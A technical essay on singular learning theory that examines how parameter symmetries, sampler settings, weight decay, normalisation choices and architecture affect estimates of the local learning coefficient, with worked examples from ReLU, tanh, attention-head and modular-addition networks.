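Once the weights are exactly on a mirror, gradient descent cannot move them off it. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, prove that training then proceeds the same as in a smaller model, with one parameter fewer for each direction perpendicular to the mirror. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, starting with some of the hidden neurons identical, and the networks stayed trapped under both plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a widely used variant. Adding a small fixed random offset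 to the weights, together with weight decay, removes the symmetry. With this change, the number of identical neurons at the start no longer affected the final loss.

### How the training method selects a factorisation

The same forces determine which factorisation an attention head or a LoRA update ends up with. Weight decay favours the balanced one, because it has the smallest sum of squared weights for a given product. Balanced factorisations also have the lowest λ.

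Without weight decay, the outcome depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent with small steps leaves the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K almost unchanged during training. If W_Q and W_K are initialized randomly at the same scale, this difference has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. A head that then learns a zero product has to divide its k columns, up to a change of basis, about equally between W_Q and W_K, so λ is again at or near its lowest value.

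LoRA usually starts with one matrix random and the other zero. Suppose the update to a 256 × 256 weight matrix has rank at most 32, and any change to that matrix would raise the fine-tuning loss. Without weight decay, the weights stay where they started, and the local learning coefficient λ is 4,096. With weight decay, the random matrix shrinks to zero, and λ is 3,968. Weight decay therefore lowers λ by 128, although nothing is learned in either case.

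## Do estimated learning coefficients respect the cancellation?

When we compare the true LLCs of two solutions whose orbits have the same dimension, the always-present symmetries cancel exactly. But in practice researchers compare estimates, which depend on the loss at a finite distance from each solution. Rescaling a neuron can therefore change the estimate even though the true LLC stays the same. The size of the error depends on the sampler's settings and on where each solution lies on its orbit.

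### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC at a solution w* as

λ̂ = nβ·(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here E is an average over random weights, drawn with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss. The second is the localising term, a penalty of strength γ that keeps the samples near w*.

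The volume law explains why the exponent λ can be estimated from an average loss. If the multiplicity is 1 and we ignore the localising term, the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is proportional to ε^λ, so the density of this volume at ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights these points by exp(−nβε). The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

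Watanabe proved that with β proportional to 1/log n, the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if the samples stay inside a fixed neighbourhood. The localising term only approximates such a neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it gives the same coefficient under certain conditions on γ, which they leave for future work.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples. It starts at w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

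Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

where η is the step size and L_B is the loss on a small batch of examples. Each step moves the weights downhill on that batch, pulls them back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight. The estimate averages the loss over the later part of the chain.

If γ is too small, the chain can move to weights with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can become negative. If γ is too large, the penalty outweighs the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10 when a chain has problems, although they used 100 for their MNIST network and their language model.

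### Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness

Earlier measures of complexity used the curvature of the loss, on the theory that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling a ReLU network changes such measures without changing the function. The one-neuron valley showed the same effect. Two networks may therefore differ in curvature only because they divide their scale between layers differently.

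The true LLC avoids this objection because it is an exponent. The estimator is an average rise in loss at one temperature, which is much closer to a flatness measure, so we need to test whether it also avoids the objection.

### Rescaling over eight orders of magnitude

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested this on a small ReLU network. They divided one layer's weights and biases by α, multiplied the next layer's weights by α, and estimated the LLC for values of α spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within statistical error. Lau and colleagues report the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

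The test did not use ordinary SGLD. Rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which would have led to "prohibitively small step size requirements". Furman and Lau therefore added a preconditioner, a diagonal matrix that gives each weight its own step size. They set its entries by hand from the known value of α, using α² for one layer and 1/α² for the next. (As printed, the entries seem to be the wrong way round, since the weights that α has enlarged need the larger steps.)

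Nobody knows the corresponding α for two networks from separate training runs. Furman and Lau say that in practice the sampler would have to learn the preconditioner as it runs. Their experiment shows that an estimate can be invariant when the sampler is given the weight rescaling in advance, not that ordinary estimates are invariant.

Neither paper gives the value of γ for this test, though Furman and Lau used γ = 1 in their other runs. The value matters because the sampled distribution contains a localising term that penalises every weight equally, whatever its scale. A correctly applied preconditioner changes how fast the sampler moves, but not the distribution it samples from, so it doesn't remove this term.

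### Why the position on an orbit can matter

Consider one direction in which the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the solution. Its true contribution to λ is ½ for any positive h. With the localising term, the samples of x follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is h/2 times this variance, so the direction contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

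to the estimate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives the same formula, summed over all directions.

A completely flat direction has h = 0 and correctly contributes nothing, so the directions along the orbit cause no error. The errors come from directions that affect the function but are not very steep.

With n = 100,000 and γ = 1, nβ is about 8,686. A direction with h = 1 then contributes almost exactly 0.5. If rescaling by 100 lowers its curvature to 0.0001, it contributes only about 0.23, although λ has not changed. (These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.)

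Rescaling lowers the curvature in only some directions. Take a neuron with *a* incoming and *b* outgoing weights, and divide the incoming weights by 100 while multiplying the outgoing weights by 100. The neuron's activations are now 100 times smaller, so changing an outgoing weight by a given amount has less effect. This lowers the curvature by a factor of 10,000 in *b* − 1 directions. The curvature rises by the same factor in *a* − 1 directions, which change the incoming weights. One more direction changes the neuron's overall strength and stays steep. Of these directions, the one-neuron valley has only the last, so its estimate is safe, but estimates for neurons with several outgoing weights are not.

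A range of eight orders of magnitude must include some α at least 10,000 times larger or smaller than 1. A curvature of 1 can then fall to 10⁻⁸, and with γ = 1 the direction would contribute almost nothing. Its contribution would stay within 1 per cent of ½ only if γ were less than about one millionth. The flat result therefore suggests that the localising term was extremely weak or absent, or that it was rescaled along with the weights.

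At the opposite extreme, when γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the contributions add up to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. The estimator is then a flatness measure, so Dinh and colleagues' objection fully applies.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* is an example of this regime. It estimates a coefficient for each of the 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of the language model Pythia-1B. At the settings for its main comparison, ranking the components by estimated coefficient gave almost the same order as ranking them by total curvature (rank correlation 0.997). The paper also found no gap between steep and flat directions. As nβ/γ increased, more and more directions began to count, so some were always near the threshold where a modest rescaling matters.

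### Errors from the step size

SGLD adds its own errors. It diverges if the step size η exceeds about 4/(nβh), where h is the curvature in the steepest direction, and it takes many steps to explore directions with little curvature. If a neuron's curvatures were all 1 before the rescaling by 100, some become 10,000 and others 0.0001. The step size must then be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the chain takes more than 20 million steps to explore the shallow directions.

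The next table shows what happens with a fixed step size of 10⁻⁷, again for n = 100,000 and γ = 1. The last column gives the expected contribution after 50,000 steps, assuming exact gradients:

| Curvature h | Contribution to λ | Estimate, perfect sampling | Estimate, SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
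| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

So a rescaling that would barely change the estimate under perfect sampling can still distort an SGLD estimate. Suppose a neuron has ten incoming and ten outgoing weights, and the relevant curvatures are close to 1. The neuron contributes 9.5 to λ, and the SGLD estimate matches this value. Rescaling the neuron by a factor of only 10 lowers the SGLD estimate to about 6.7, while perfect sampling would give 9.4.

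### Symmetries that preserve distances

In plain SGLD, the localising term and the noise depend only on distances in weight space. Swapping two neurons or reversing a tanh neuron's signs preserves those distances, so the estimates at the original and transformed solutions are the same apart from random variation.

The same is true when we rotate an attention head's queries and keys together. But most changes of basis also stretch some directions, which can change the estimate just as rescaling does. Rotating the residual stream preserves distances if the normalisation gains are all equal. If the gains differ, the weights that compensate for them are stretched too.

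### Weight decay

Weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry. If we add a penalty μ(w² + q²) to the one-neuron loss (wq − θ)², the solutions with wq = θ no longer all have the same loss. For small positive μ, the penalized loss has a single minimum with positive w and q, where w = q, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. The network can still compute the same functions, but weights that compute the same function can now have different penalties.

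If the sampler used this penalised loss, the estimate would include part of the architectural redundancy as complexity. The loss has curvature 4μ along the valley that was flat without the penalty. With μ = 0.0001, n = 100,000 and γ = 1, this would add about 0.39 to the estimate per such neuron.

Lau and colleagues avoid this by leaving weight decay out of the loss they use for sampling, even for networks they trained with it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly recommends using the same loss function to compare models trained with different hyperparameters.

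If the sampled loss omits the penalty, the trained weights are not quite at a minimum of that loss, which lowers the estimate. In the example, training with weight decay stops at wq = θ − μ, where the unpenalised loss is μ². The sampler can easily reach lower losses, so the estimate becomes roughly ½ − nβμ². The difference is negligible for μ = 0.0001, but for μ = 0.01 the estimate is about −0.37.

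Lau and colleagues tried no non-zero weight decay rate below 0.01 on ResNet18. They found that stronger weight decay went with lower LLC estimates, and this bias could explain part of that trend. But weight decay can also raise the estimates by shrinking the weights that feed into ResNet18's batch normalisation. Halving those weights leaves the function unchanged but quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to them. Without known values of λ, it is hard to tell how much of the trend is real.

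One remedy is to replace the training targets with the network's own outputs, which makes w* an exact minimum of the sampled loss. Furman and Lau did this when they tracked a linear network during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* compares predictions with the checkpoint's for the same reason.

### Tests against known coefficients

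Deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices with no activation function between them, can be used to test the estimator because their learning coefficients are known. Furman and Lau found that SGLD estimates agreed closely with theory for networks with up to 100 million parameters, after they tuned SGLD's settings for each range of network sizes. However, they compared the estimates with the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on the λ of the solution they sampled.

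In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) instead constructed solutions whose own λ they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions available, and others were typically less degenerate. They tested five samplers with γ = 1, a million examples and chains of 50,000 steps.

Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. Two adaptive samplers, which adjust each weight's step size during the run, overestimated λ at the less degenerate solutions and were closer to the truth at the most degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates.

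SGLD underestimates the lower value, and the adaptive samplers overestimate the higher one. Both patterns would tend to exaggerate a true difference between two solutions, though a comparison may still get their order right.

The adaptive samplers also ranked networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, at least in the larger models. But the networks in that test differed in depth, width and rank, so their coefficients could be far apart. Two checkpoints from one training run may be much harder to put in order.

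The benchmark also provides little evidence about rescaling. Hitchcock and Hoogland moved each solution along its orbit with random changes of basis, but kept these mild so the weights would stay numerically stable. Each change of basis stretched or shrank a direction by a factor of at most about 1.65. Trained networks could be much less balanced than these solutions.

Adaptive samplers do not automatically correct for rescaling either. The one Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend uses RMSProp, which divides the step size by the typical size of a weight's gradient. If rescaling makes a weight 100 times larger, its gradient becomes 100 times smaller, so RMSProp multiplies the step size by 100. The hand-set preconditioner would multiply it by 10,000, so RMSProp only partly corrects the mismatch. An equal penalty on every weight would also still favour some positions on the orbit.

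*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides more test cases by presenting an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for models with two parameters. It also notes that SGLD has no convergence guarantee and that its settings are hard to calibrate without known values.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the losses u² and u²v² for validation. Both have λ = 1/2, but the second has multiplicity 2. At the inverse temperature used, 10,000, the logarithm in the volume law lowers the expected estimate for u²v² by roughly 0.1, even with perfect sampling. Two estimates can therefore differ because of multiplicity even when λ is the same.

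### Comparing checkpoints with fixed settings

Lau and colleagues choose the sampler's settings in a calibration run, then use them for every checkpoint and training run in an experiment, so differences between estimates can't come from changes in γ or η. But if the weights move along their orbits during training, the same γ and η can produce different errors at different checkpoints.

The Pythia-1B experiments suggest that weight scale matters in practice. They measured how well a linear readout of the model's activations could recover the distance to the last unmatched bracket. SGLD estimates for individual components tended to rise as this information became easier to recover, with a median correlation of 0.61 after controlling for training time and loss. Also controlling for the size of each component's weights lowered the correlation to 0.46, and to 0.24 on an easier version of the task.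 The reciprocal of weight size alone had a correlation of 0.51.

These chains used a very weak localising term and moved far from the trained weights. Stronger localisation did not solve the problem. At γ = 100, a common setting, the chains still ended about three to seven times the typical size of a weight away, and most of the estimates were negative. Keeping the chains close enough to preserve the model's predictions required γ of around 700,000, and at that strength the loss had almost no influence on the samples.

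The paper's alternative is to measure each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. If the sizes come from the checkpoint being measured, rescaling a whole layer no longer affects the estimate, although rescaling individual neurons still can. The comparisons across training, however, use sizes from the final checkpoint, so that a given step means the same change in the weights throughout. Drift in the scale of the weights can therefore still affect those results.

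For ReLU networks, we could remove much of this dependence by rescaling every neuron before sampling so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. We can also measure the error by rescaling a checkpoint by a known amount and estimating its LLC again with the same settings. Rescaling cannot change the true LLC, so any change in the estimate beyond sampling noise is an error.

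## What changes when the compared models have different architectures?

Two architectures usually have different numbers of weights and different always-present symmetries. Their LLCs can therefore differ before either network has learned anything.

Suppose the task is to learn a linear map from 10 inputs to 10 outputs, with squared loss and inputs that vary in every direction. A dense layer stores the map as one 10 × 10 matrix, which has 100 weights. A factorised layer stores it as a product of two 10 × 10 matrices, which have 200 weights and a 100-dimensional family of basis changes. The dense layer is a regular model, so λ = 50 whatever the map is. For the factorised layer, the formula of Varadarajan and colleagues gives λ at the balanced factorisation:

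| Rank of the map | λ, dense | λ, factorised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 47 |
| 0 | 50 | 37.5 |

At full rank, the extra 100 weights only add 100 flat directions, so the two layers have the same λ. At rank 0, both layers compute the zero function, but their coefficients differ by 12.5. The difference depends on the rank, so no fixed correction can make the two columns agree. The dense layer's LLC also cannot be used to detect a low-rank map.

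Width can also change λ. A network with one hidden ReLU neuron has λ = 3/2 when it computes ReLU(x). With a second neuron, λ is still 3/2 if the spare neuron is dead, but it is 11/6 or 2 in the other arrangements described earlier. The result of comparing the two networks therefore depends on which solution the wider one reached in training.

Architecture can change the learning coefficient λ even when the networks have equal parameter counts. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* considers networks that apply the same 2 × 2 matrix several times and square the activations in between. The matrix has two free parameters, and when both are zero, every network outputs zero. λ is 3/4 with one layer, 1/4 with two, 3/28 with three, 1/20 with four and 3/124 with five. Each squaring doubles the powers to which the earlier layers' weights enter the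 output, so small changes to the parameters from zero affect the output less in deeper networks.

The estimation error also depends on the architecture. With the same settings, SGLD underestimated λ by 9.7 per cent for the one-layer network and by 75.2 per cent for the five-layer one. The true coefficients differ by a factor of 31, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 110.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

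Two architectures can have identical weight matrices and still have different learning coefficients. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) proves this for LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its d inputs, so its outputs add up to zero. They therefore lie on a hyperplane (a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions) through the origin.

Suppose a linear layer with an m × d weight matrix W reads these outputs. If we add the same number to every entry in one row of W, the layer's output doesn't change, because that number multiplies a sum that is always zero. We can choose a different number for each row, so there are m flat directions. The squared loss grows quadratically in the other m(d − 1) directions, provided that the data vary in every direction within the hyperplane and some W fits the targets perfectly. This gives

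λ = m(d − 1)/2

RMSNorm instead places its outputs on a sphere around the origin. No hyperplane contains the sphere, so if the data cover it well enough, every change in W alters the output for some input, and λ = md/2. λ is therefore m/2 lower with LayerNorm than with RMSNorm.

The row-shift symmetry is always present because LayerNorm centres any input it receives. It affects comparisons between a LayerNorm network and an RMSNorm network, but not comparisons between two LayerNorm networks.

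Chun's proof covers a single linear layer with squared loss and a target that the layer can match exactly. For deeper networks, Chun conjectures that the same reduction applies to each normalised layer when all other weights are frozen. The flat directions remain in deeper networks, because a change that leaves a layer's output alone cannot affect anything after it. It is not known whether the same m directions would each contribute a full 1/2 under RMSNorm, since they could contribute less in a singular network.

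Most LayerNorms also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain and add a learned shift, but Chun left both out of the experiments. Non-zero gains only tilt the hyperplane. If a shift moves the hyperplane away from the origin, a linear layer keeps its flat directions only if it has a bias, which can absorb the resulting constant. In a complete transformer, LayerNorm also allows slightly fewer rotations of the residual stream than RMSNorm does, so the reductions of m/2 don't account for the whole difference.

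### How well do the measurements agree?

Chun trained single layers on 2,000 random input vectors to copy a randomly initialised "teacher" with the same architecture, then estimated λ with SGLD. Each result is the median over five random seeds. With 12 inputs and between two and eight outputs, LayerNorm lowered the estimate by roughly m/2, where m is the number of outputs. With four outputs, the reduction stayed close to 2.0 as the number of inputs rose from 6 to 18. RMSNorm produced almost no reduction.

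At ten outputs, the median reduction was 3.68 ± 2.07, although the theory predicts 5. The reductions for individual seeds fell into two groups, one near 3 and the other between 7 and 8. Chun regards this as a failure of the estimator and does not count it as support for the theory.

Another experiment used a layer with five inputs and four outputs and placed the input data on different surfaces. A flat surface lowered the estimate by 2.11, close to the theoretical drop of 2, while three curved surfaces changed it by at most 0.14. However, the estimates themselves were 12.0 for unrestricted inputs and 9.9 for the flat surface, where the theory gives 10 and 8. The theory would give almost exactly the estimated values for a layer with a bias, so the layer may have had one, although Chun describes it as bias-free.

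The result depends on whether some hyperplane contains all the data. Chun describes it as a threshold between flat and curved surfaces, which works for surfaces with d − 1 dimensions. But a curved surface with fewer dimensions can still lie inside a hyperplane, as the sphere containing LayerNorm's outputs does.

The true λ jumps by m/2 as soon as the data leave the hyperplane, whereas the estimates rise gradually. When Chun added a wide bump of height 1 to the flat surface, the estimate rose by 1.32, out of an expected 2. A narrow bump of the same height, which few data points reached, raised it by only 0.10. When few points leave the hyperplane, the loss has little curvature in the affected directions, and the localising term hides such directions. An RMSNorm network whose activations have means very close to zero could therefore produce estimates like those of a LayerNorm network.

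Softmax outputs also lie on a hyperplane, but they add up to 1, so their hyperplane does not pass through the origin. Adding a number to every entry in a row of W therefore adds the same number to that row's output. If the layer has a bias, subtracting the number from that output's bias cancels the change, which again gives m flat directions, but without a bias there are none. For four outputs, the predicted reductions are 2.0 with a bias and 0 without one, and Chun measured 2.26 and −0.24. Chun used random points on the same hyperplane as inputs instead of actual softmax outputs, because the estimator needs data with more variance.

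Chun conjectures that λ also falls by m/2 if a LayerNorm follows the linear layer and there is no bias. The estimated reduction in this case was −0.92 ± 0.86 over five seeds, so λ appeared to rise. Chun attributes this to a poorly calibrated baseline and leaves the question open.

However, the conjecture looks doubtful. LayerNorm cancels a constant only if the constant is the same for all m outputs, and that freedom also exists for unrestricted inputs. By this count the reduction should be zero, which is about one standard deviation from the estimate.

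### Measuring only some of the weights

Choosing which weights to measure can change the baseline in the same way as choosing a different architecture. Wang and colleagues introduced the weight-refined LLC, which freezes all the weights outside a chosen set and applies the volume law to those in the set. They estimate it by running SGLD on the chosen weights only. Freezing weights removes every symmetry that would require those weights to change in compensation.

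For example, suppose an attention head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, are d × k and have full rank, and every change in their product W_Q W_Kᵀ can be detected from the data. If both matrices can vary, their joint learning coefficient is dk − k²/2, as we saw earlier.

If we freeze W_K, it can no longer compensate for a basis change in W_Q. Every change in W_Q alters the product, so the loss is quadratic in all dk entries and λ = dk/2. Freezing W_Q instead gives the same value for W_K. The two weight-refined coefficients sum to dk, which is k²/2 more than the joint value. With d = 4 and k = 2, the sum is 8 and the joint value is 6. With d = 256 and k = 32, they are 8,192 and 7,680. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Varadarajan and colleagues make this comparison, but it follows from the joint formula.

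The sum can also be too small. If the product has rank r and the factorisation is balanced, each matrix has only r non-zero columns. With W_K frozen, only the matching r columns of W_Q affect the product, so its coefficient is dr/2. For d = 4 and k = 2, this gives:

| Rank | W_Q alone | W_K alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

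At rank 0, both matrices are zero, so changing one while the other stays frozen has no effect. Each matrix on its own therefore has a coefficient of zero, even though the pair has a coefficient of 3.5.

Weight-refined coefficients are therefore not shares of a total. They are guaranteed to add up only when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each set of weights, which is rare in neural networks because their layers multiply one another's outputs.

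### Comparing attention heads

Wang and colleagues used weight-refined coefficients to compare the 16 attention heads of the small two-layer transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied. With a model width of 256 and a head width of 32, each head has 32,768 weights, excluding biases. Its two basis changes form a 2,048-dimensional family. If these were the only source of degeneracy, λ would be 15,360 for every head.

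The heads that Wang and colleagues compare all have the same number of weights and the same basis changes, so neither accounts for a difference between them. Wang and colleagues do not discuss symmetries as a reason for comparing heads. Heads whose matrices have different ranks are an exception, because their orbits have different dimensions. A head and an MLP block differ in both weight count and basis changes, which complicates rankings that mix the two, such as the one for Pythia-1B.

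The researchers classified the heads independently by where each head attends and which predictions get worse without it. Some heads attend to the previous token. Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, so after "A B … A" they predict B. Most of the others memorise common token sequences.

The coefficients of different heads followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group the heads by their curves, the groups matched the head types. In the second layer, for example, the algorithm separated the two induction heads from the six others. The same groups also appeared in three more training runs, with a few errors. In one run, the method misclassified a previous-token head as one that attends to the current token.

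The two induction heads had almost identical coefficients at the end of training, but when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of the training text, one head's coefficient was clearly higher. Removing that head mainly hurt predictions of repeated sequences containing punctuation and special characters. Two heads can therefore have equal coefficients on one dataset even though they have learned different things.

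The estimates are probably far from the true values. With the settings used, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with curvature 1 contributes only about 0.07 instead of 0.5. The final ordering of the heads was also similar to their ordering by total curvature, which changes when a head's weights are rescaled, even if the heads have the same shape. The match with independently identified head types is still good evidence that the curves can distinguish heads, but it doesn't show that one head's true coefficient is higher than another's.

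Later researchers have focused more on how a head's coefficient responds to a change in the data than on its size. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility, which is roughly the rate at which a head's weight-refined coefficient changes when a small amount of different data enters the training distribution. They calculate a susceptibility for each head and token, then subtract the head's average over all tokens. This cancels a term that depends only on the head, which makes heads with different baselines easier to compare. In the same small transformer, the remaining patterns separated the induction heads and the heads that support them from the rest.

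*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies the method over the course of training and reports that similar token patterns appeared in the same regions of a two-dimensional map of susceptibilities in all four training runs. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Pythia-14M, and found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens. Half the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, a different technique for finding interpretable patterns in a network's activations.

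### Bayesian complexity or learned structure?

Whether an architectural difference in λ is a problem depends on what we want to know. If we want to choose between two models on Bayesian grounds, we should keep the difference in the comparison, because the free energy penalty is λ log n regardless of why λ is low.

Suppose the true map in the 10 × 10 example is zero, and we have 1,000 examples. The dense and factorised layers can both fit the data perfectly, but the factorised layer's learning coefficient λ is lower by 12.5. The evidence therefore favours the factorised layer by a factor of about 1,000^12.5, or 10^37, up to a constant. The usual criterion for regular models, which penalises each parameter by (log n)/2, would instead favour the dense layer by a factor of 10^150. A Bayesian comparison of these two layers should therefore use the difference in λ.

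Both layers have learned the zero map, so the difference in λ does not reflect a difference in learned structure. The factorised layer has a lower λ only because more of its weight settings produce a map close to zero.

Chun's m/2 reduction in λ does not mean that Bayesian model comparison would favor LayerNorm. Each layer in the experiments copied a teacher of its own kind, so the LayerNorm and RMSNorm layers had different targets. On the same data, one type of layer would usually fit better, and with enough examples that advantage would outweigh any difference in λ.

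Chun also looked at whether the choice of normalisation affects what networks learn. Some transformers develop attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Chun suggests that LayerNorm might encourage them by favouring low-rank value matrices. Early tests with a small attention-only transformer showed no significant effect of the choice of normalisation, though Chun thinks one might appear in larger models or on other tasks.

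## Which symmetries can be mistaken for learned structure?

Two networks with the same architecture can compute the same function and still have different LLCs, as in the earlier examples of ReLU networks and attention heads. Someone who saw only the two LLCs might conclude that the networks had learned different things. This risk is easy to see in a network of two tanh neurons, because it has no continuous symmetry that is present at all weights and would need to be subtracted.

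### Two tanh neurons

The network has four weights and computes

f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x)

Let the loss be the mean squared error, with inputs spread over an interval.

Suppose the target needs both neurons, so all four weights are non-zero and w₂ is neither w₁ nor −w₁. A small change in any weight then alters the function in a way that changes in the other three cannot cancel. The loss is quadratic in all four directions, so λ = 2.

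Now let the target be a single neuron, a·tanh(wx), with a and w non-zero. In one exact solution, the first neuron reproduces the target, a₂ is zero, and w₂ is any non-zero value other than w or −w. Changing w₂ there has no effect on the function, but the other three weights each change it independently, so λ = 3/2.

The neurons can also share the work. Both then have the input weight w, and a₁ and a₂ are non-zero numbers that add up to a. If we change the input weights to w + u₁ and w + u₂, the output becomes

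(a₁ + a₂)·tanh(wx) + (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂)·x·tanh′(wx) + ½(a₁u₁² + a₂u₂²)·x²·tanh″(wx) + …

The three functions of x are independent, so each coefficient has to match the target separately. The first must equal a and the second must be zero, and each condition adds 1/2 to λ. When both hold, the third coefficient equals a₁a₂(u₁ − u₂)²/(2a). The loss therefore grows with the fourth power of the gap between the input weights, which adds 1/4. The remaining direction, which moves output weight from one neuron to the other, is flat and adds nothing, so the total is λ = 5/4.

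The merged solution (learning coefficient 5/4) and the silent one (3/2) compute the same function. With a million examples, a Bayesian comparison still favours the merged solution by a factor of about 32, up to a constant, because its learning coefficient is lower.

The gap can be much wider with more spare neurons. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives bounds on λ for two arrangements of the spare neurons. For tanh networks with one input, the lower of the two bounds equals the known learning coefficient of the whole model. Suppose nine neurons compute a function that needs only one. Half the parameter count is 9, and λ depends on what the other eight neurons are doing:

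| Eight spare neurons, all with output weight zero | λ |
|---|---|
| Input weights copied from the working neuron | 2.375 |
| Input weights zero | 2.4 |
| Distinct non-zero input weights | 5 |

The first two values follow from Kurumadani's formulas. In the third row, each spare output weight adds 1/2, as in the two-neuron network.

Even the order of the first two rows depends on the number of spare neurons. Kurumadani's bounds for the two rows are equal at nine spare neurons, and from ten onwards the bound is lower for the neurons with zero input weights. For activation functions similar to swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, copied input weights give an equal or lower bound up to 17 spare neurons.

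### Could λ describe internal organisation?

One reply is that λ describes a point in weight space, not just the function. Interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its function as well as which function it computes. The merged and silent networks are organised differently, so perhaps λ should differ too.

The online post *A simple sketch of the role data structure plays in loss landscape* proposes a way for structure in the data to affect λ. Suppose a transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation, leaves the data distribution unchanged, and we can imitate it by changing the weights. This weight change then leaves the model's distribution unchanged, which creates a flat direction if the transformation is continuous.

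Whether the weights can imitate the transformation may depend on the features the network has learned. Two weight settings could therefore produce the same distribution while only one has the extra flat direction. The post suggests this helps explain why training produces internal symmetries that mirror the data.

The post's worked example does not quite establish the effect. In its model, the probability of x is proportional to exp(θ·T(x)), where T is a fixed list of features. If no combination of the features is constant, each distribution comes from exactly one θ, so a transformation of θ that preserves the distribution cannot change θ. For example, take points on a circle with the features cos x and sin x. The uniform distribution is unchanged by rotation, but it corresponds to θ = 0, which rotation also leaves unchanged. The model is regular there, with λ = 1.

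Networks can also be organised differently and have the same λ. Hoogland describes a parameter-dependent symmetry called weight annihilation, in which several non-zero weights combine to have no effect. In the tanh network, this happens when two neurons have the same input weight and opposite output weights, which gives the zero function and λ = 1. Two silent neurons with distinct non-zero input weights also give the zero function and λ = 1, although the first network contains two possibly large signals that cancel and the second contains no signal. If all four weights are zero, λ falls to 2/3.

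So λ reflects some features of internal organisation but not others. Modular addition is a good task for testing which ones it reflects, because researchers know what a structured solution looks like.

### Counting neurons in modular addition

Cullen and colleagues study a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime p. Each number is represented by p inputs, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, so the network has 2p inputs. It has p outputs, one for each possible answer. Its K hidden neurons square their inputs and have no biases.

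A neuron has 3p weights, so by the formula given earlier it contributes (3p − 1)/2 at a typical exact solution. If the network isn't too wide, this gives

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 7 and K = 10, λ is 100, while half the parameter count is 105.

Cullen and colleagues add that a special solution may contain fewer than K distinct non-zero neurons. Under some regularity conditions, they then replace K with the number of distinct ones. If only six of the ten are distinct, this gives λ = 60. Merged and silent neurons would add nothing to λ, so it would depend only on the number of distinct non-zero neurons.

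However, 60 is the coefficient of a network with only six neurons. A ten-neuron network computing the same function has more ways to depart from it. If a silent neuron has zero outgoing weights and non-zero incoming weights, changing any of its p outgoing weights alters the output, and in general the other neurons cannot cancel the change to first order. The neuron therefore adds p/2, or 3.5, to λ. Four such neurons raise λ from 60 to 74.

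Duplicate neurons, which have the same incoming weights and proportional outgoing weights, add a different amount to λ. For each duplicate pair, 13 directions pull the incoming weights apart and 6 make the outgoing weights disproportionate, not counting rescaling. These 19 directions affect the function at second order at most, so they enter the loss at fourth order and each contributes 1/4. A duplicate therefore adds 4.75. If four of the six working neurons each have a duplicate, λ is 79.

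The merged solution has a higher λ than the silent one here, but it had a lower one in the two-neuron tanh network. So we can't infer from a fall in λ alone whether neurons have merged or gone silent.

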